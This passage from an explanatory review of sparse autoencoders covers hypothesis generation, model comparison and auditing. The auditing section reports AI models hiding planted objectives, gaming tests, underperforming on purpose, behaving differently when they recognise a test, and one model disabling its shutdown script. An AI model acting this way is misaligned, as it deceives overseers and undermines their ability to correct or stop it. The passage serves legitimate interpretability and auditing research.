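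He and colleagues measure precision by dividing the change in the intended attribute by the average change in other attributes. CASL scored 4.47 for smiling, compared with 3.20 for Asyrp, which learns edits to the same kind of activations without an autoencoder. For "big nose", the scores were 1.06 and 0.94. The standard deviations across images were about 2 for smiling and 0.6 for "big nose", so the small difference for "big nose" is weak evidence that the autoencoder helps.

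### Compared with a probe and an ordinary autoencoder

A researcher could get many of the same benefits by training a probe for the chosen concept and using an ordinary autoencoder for everything else. A supervised autoencoder has to do better than this combination to justify the extra training, especially since adding a concept later may mean retraining the autoencoder.

The evidence so far favours the probe for detection. It matched the labels better than sparse shift autoencoders did on all four real datasets. In AlignSAE's two-hop task, a linear probe recognised the relations with about 100% accuracy, so the slots could not improve on it. Ding and colleagues compared their concept part with other image methods but not with a plain probe on the same activations.

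AlignSAE's slots gave better control than a linear probe on two-hop swaps. But Yang and colleagues steered with the probe's weights, which were trained to tell relations apart. Differences of class means or directions from distributed alignment search would be stronger baselines, because they are better suited to changing an activation. CASL's comparison with Asyrp is closer to such a test, but it concerns images.

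Training the two parts together could still have an advantage. If a researcher adds a probe to an ordinary dictionary, other latents may continue to represent the same concept, and editing the probe's direction may leave them active. AlignSAE's orthogonality term is meant to prevent this, and its swaps mostly failed without it. Researchers could test whether joint training is worthwhile by fitting a slot, a probe and a difference of class means to the same labels, including some conflict examples, and comparing how well each detects and changes the concept on new conflicts.

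## Finding concepts that nobody has labelled

A sparse autoencoder offers thousands of candidate concepts that nobody had to think of first. This can help when, for example, an editor wants to know why some headlines get more clicks than others. A dense probe trained on past clicks might predict which of two headlines will do better, but the editor can't tell from its long list of weights what readers respond to. The editor could label headlines for humour or bad news and test those concepts, but would learn nothing about concepts they hadn't thought to label.

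### Known and unknown concepts

In *Position*, Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues argue that discovery of this kind is what sparse autoencoders are good for. Detection and steering start with a concept the researcher has already named, whereas discovery produces the concept as its output. A concept counts as "unknown" here if the researcher can't say in advance that it answers the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, the editor knows what surprise is but may not know that it predicts clicks.

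On this account, the negative and positive results are compatible because they come from different kinds of task. Autoencoders did worse than simpler methods at detecting, steering towards or removing concepts that researchers had specified, but they did well when researchers asked an open question, such as how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied this with a closely related method. After a first line ending in "grab it", they found active units for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit", the word that later ended the second line. The model had apparently planned the rhyme, and further experiments supported this.

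*Position* gives two reasons for the negative results. A reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, which hurts detection, and language models are already trained to follow instructions, which makes prompting hard to beat for steering. The first reason also applies to discovery, since nobody can discover a concept that the autoencoder has dropped. But a latent's mistakes can do less harm in discovery than in detection. The "animal" latent in the earlier example of absorption is a poor detector because it misses 95 of 100 texts. For discovery, the other five may be enough to suggest the name "animal", and a language model can then check all the texts for animals without using the latent.

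This explains the detection results better than the known–unknown distinction does by itself. It also shows that the argument would be weaker if other methods discovered unknown concepts as well as autoencoders do, because a probe's inability to discover them doesn't make an autoencoder the best alternative. Evidence that latents beat probes at detecting known concepts would do less to weaken the argument. It would mean that autoencoders are more useful than *Position* assumes, which the paper allows for.

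### From headlines to hypotheses

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, developed a method for questions like the editor's. It works as follows:

1. Convert each text into an embedding, a single list of 1,536 numbers for the whole text, and train a TopK autoencoder with roughly a thousand latents on these embeddings.
2. Predict the outcome, such as clicks, from the latents. An L1 penalty sets most of the weights to zero, and the researcher adjusts it until exactly 20 latents remain.
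3. Show GPT-4o ten texts with high strengths and ten with low strengths for each remaining latent, and ask what distinguishes them. Repeat this to get three descriptions, and keep the one that a second language model can use most accurately to sort other texts.
4. Have the second language model mark which texts in a held-out set contain each described concept. Test whether these marks predict the outcome.

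The method needs labels for the outcome but not for the concepts. The last step doesn't use the latents, so a misleading description should fail the test instead of producing a false discovery.

The strength of a hypothesis is its separation, which is the average outcome for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. Headlines that mention being surprised, shocked or unprepared had a separation of 0.16, so they were 16 percentage points more likely than other headlines to be the better of two for the same article. Headlines that ask the reader a question had a separation of −0.12.

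Movva and colleagues also prove how much of a latent's separation its description must keep. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the size of the separation can change by at most

δ = (1 − m)/q

where m is the lower of the description's precision and recall, and q is the share of texts without the concept or the share on which the latent is inactive, whichever is lower. If m is 0.9 and q is 0.95, δ is about 0.11. A latent with a separation of 0.16 then has a description with a separation of at least 0.05. If m is only 0.8, δ is 0.21 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Most of the effects in the headline data are about this small, so the test on held-out texts is essential.

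They compared the method with three others, using 20 hypotheses from each method on each dataset. BERTopic groups similar texts into topics, which a language model names. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome and has a language model name the network's neurons. HypoGeniC gives labelled examples to a language model and prompts it for hypotheses directly. The table gives the number of hypotheses that were statistically significant on held-out texts, after correcting for testing 20 at once.

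| Method | Headlines and clicks | Restaurant reviews and ratings | Speeches in Congress and party | Cost for the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 15 | 15 | 15 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | $11.02 |

NLParam and HypoGeniC could use at most 20,000 texts because of their cost, while the autoencoder used all 114,000 training speeches. This limit belongs in the comparison, since being able to use all the data is an advantage. The headline data had fewer than 10,000 training examples, so the limit can't explain the gap there.

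Counting significant hypotheses favours methods that produce varied hypotheses. This suits discovery, but how well the hypotheses together predict the outcome also matters. On restaurant reviews, HypoGeniC's hypotheses explained 78% of the variation in ratings, slightly more than the autoencoder's 76%. However, one of HypoGeniC's best predictors was obvious: whether a review expresses disappointment with the overall experience. The autoencoder's hypotheses included more specific complaints, such as food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

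Some of the patterns the autoencoder found were new even in well-studied data. Earlier researchers had published 300 short phrases that distinguish Republican from Democratic speeches. Counts of these phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61, and adding 33 hypotheses from the autoencoder raised this to 0.74. Of the 33 hypotheses, 28 still predicted party after accounting for the phrases.

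The dictionary's faults still show in these results. In a test on Wikipedia articles with five known topics, the method identified two of them exactly. It described another as New York State highways when the topic was roads across the northeastern United States. A detector for the narrower concept would miss the other roads, but a researcher who reads the hypothesis can try a broader one.

Correlated concepts also remain a problem. For example, a headline about surprise may get more clicks because it also promises a video. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the selection step to account for other variables that the researcher names. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) instead recommends generating and testing many hypotheses together, an approach that can use an autoencoder already trained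 on other text. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the idea to text written by AI, using latents to find telltale language and building classifiers from it.

### Can a language model do the same?

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used latents to find how one chatbot's answers differ from those of others. They passed the answers through a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, recorded which of its latents were active, and looked for the largest differences in frequency. Grok 4, for example, clarified ambiguities more often than other leading models, by 20 percentage points. Asking a language model to list the differences instead cost two to eight times as much, and the differences it proposed were smaller on average.

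They also planted ten texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The latents revealed the combinations. A language model that read the texts found the combinations only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) improved the language-model method and found that it did about as well as latents at comparing two chatbots. Neel Nanda is a co-author of both studies. Kempf and colleagues also criticise the earlier measure of success because it combines how often a hypothesis applies with how often it is right. A hypothesis that applies to 10% of answer pairs and always points to the right chatbot gives a difference of 10 percentage points. So does one that applies to every pair but is right only 55% of the time, since 55 − 45 = 10. They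 therefore report frequency and accuracy separately.

The two methods found different things. When a new version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, the language model described them as tables, while the latents showed more "|" and "-" characters. The latents also directly showed an increase in mathematical notation. In another comparison, only the language model detected the difference in answer length, which averaged 68 tokens for one chatbot and 496 for the other.

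Neither method detected that researchers had trained one chatbot to assume its user was a woman. The assumption never appeared in the chatbot's answers to the test prompts, and a reader model can detect only what is in the text. Latents from the chatbot's own activations might have revealed it.

These results weaken the claim that autoencoders are especially suited to discovery, at least for comparing chatbots. Kempf and colleagues didn't repeat the test with planted combinations, so latents may still have an advantage there. Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar result with faulty datasets. Latents made the faults easier to find, but the team later found them without latents.

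### Searching for hidden behaviour

Auditors of a language model also have to search without knowing what might be wrong with it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Sam Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then challenged four teams to identify the objective, and three succeeded.

That success doesn't show how much any one tool contributed, and people who know the answer can't repeat the audit. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent that can repeat an audit with different tools. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per audit.

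With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit. The best tool, with a success rate of 58%, doesn't use activations. A second language model writes the beginnings of many different texts, and the audited model continues them without the usual chat format. The continuations can include information that the model leaves out of its replies as an assistant. Marks and colleagues had already used a simpler version of this technique in their game.

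Latents did help in one case. Some models were trained to be sceptical of proposals to regulate AI. On one of them, latents for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about regulation, but other tools helped more:

| Tools | Successful audits out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 1 |
| Chat and sparse autoencoder | 8 |
| Chat and activation oracle (a language model that describes activations in words) | 14 |
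| Chat and varied text completions | 15 |

In another case, the latents were informative but the agent didn't use them. The model cheated on programming problems by writing code that only returned the expected test results. Latents for the input and output formats of programming contests were active, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might have followed the clue. The autoencoder also couldn't learn a latent for anything that the later training added, because Goodfire had trained it on the original Llama model.

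The choice of test models affects such comparisons. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how readily test models state their planted bias and how often an auditor found it without interpretability tools. Prompting may therefore look better in tests than it would against a model that reveals less. But in *AuditBench*, interpretability tools did no better on the models trained most strongly not to confess. On average, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. However, Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which prompting alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

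AI companies also use autoencoders in real audits. Anthropic lists their latents among the practical tools in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, along with activation oracles and attribution graphs, which trace how parts of a model influence each other. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the company's work on Claude Mythos Preview, describes an autoencoder trained about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its latents have names such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The auditors estimated which latents most affected the model's behaviour by calculating how small changes in them would alter its output.

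An auditor can use names like these to find a worrying passage, but the names don't show what the model was doing there. A latent for guilt might be active because the text describes wrongdoing. Anthropic reports that its interpretability analyses of a later model, Claude Mythos 5, indicate the model is aware that some of its reckless or destructive actions are transgressive. A latent's name alone could not support that claim.

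Another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had stopped misbehaving in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, an essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes how Anthropic researchers auditing the model subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, after which the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Autoencoders did no better than that vector. This fits the argument in *Position*, because the auditors already knew which concept they wanted to change.

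### What the tool is for

Researchers disagree about what a dictionary of latents is for. The most ambitious hope is a complete inventory of what a model represents. The team at Google DeepMind took up autoencoders partly because they might provide an interpretable description of any activation. The team now thinks that a near-complete account of how a model works is far out of reach, though it doesn't rule one out. Another reason for doubt is that each training run would give a different inventory.

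A more modest view is that an autoencoder is a form of clustering that suggests hypotheses. A TopK autoencoder with k set to 1 assigns each activation to one direction, and activations assigned to the same direction form a group. With k set to 50, each activation belongs to 50 overlapping groups. Jiang and colleagues compare latents to tags on a text in *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*. A group can be useful even if the model has no corresponding feature, and differences between training runs matter less, because a second run may offer more hypotheses. But on this view, autoencoders have to compete with every other source of hypotheses, including ordinary clustering and language models.

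The team at Google DeepMind now sees autoencoders as one tool among several. The team's *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* calls them "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery" but recommends that researchers who know what they want to study build a dataset for it. The team gave autoencoders lower priority because it thought the field was investing too much in them. It spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and says it would have learned faster by testing them on practical tasks instead of improving reconstruction.

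It also recommends trying simple methods before complicated ones. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script meant to shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. They changed the prompt to make clear that shutting down took priority, and the model always complied. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda, who leads the team, calls himself "a big convert to probes" and argues for a portfolio of methods.

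A commenter on the essay objects that the most important scientific breakthroughs rarely begin with a plan for how they will be useful. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. Discovery with autoencoders suits both curiosity-driven research and research with a planned use, as long as researchers check the results independently, as Movva and colleagues did.

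### When a search finds nothing

Finding no latent for a concept is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it, because a dictionary can split, absorb or miss the concept. The evidence is also weak for reasons unrelated to how the autoencoder learned its latents.

A latent may be missing from a public collection because someone removed it. The autoencoder that Jiang and colleagues used has 65,536 latents, but they found descriptions for only 61,521. They suggest that this may be because Goodfire removed many latents for harmful concepts. If someone searches that collection for a dangerous subject and finds nothing, the cause may be Goodfire's choices rather than anything about Llama.

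Even a latent that tracks its concept perfectly stays inactive on texts that don't involve the concept. In *AuditBench*, the agent saw latents from 50 general prompts. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. General prompts would rarely trigger this behaviour, and none of the interpretability tools helped the agent find it.

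How much a failed search should change someone's mind depends on how often the same search succeeds when the concept is there. Suppose a researcher starts out 50% confident that a model represents a concept, and the search never gives false positives. If it finds a share s of the concepts that are present, the researcher's confidence after finding nothing should be

(1 − s)/(2 − s)

| Share of represented concepts that the search finds | Confidence after finding nothing |
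|---|---|
| 18% | 45% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 95% | 5% |

The first row matches the improved autoencoder for the Othello model, which had good latents for 33 of the 180 board features that probes could detect. If such a search finds nothing, the researcher's view should barely change.

For a concept that someone can name, the remedy is to collect labels and train a dense probe on the raw activations. If the probe fails despite good labels, that is better evidence that the model lacks the concept, though the model may still represent it at another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't read. Nobody can collect labels for a concept that nobody has thought of, so auditors can only estimate how often their search succeeds by trying it on models with planted behaviours. Behaviours that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find.
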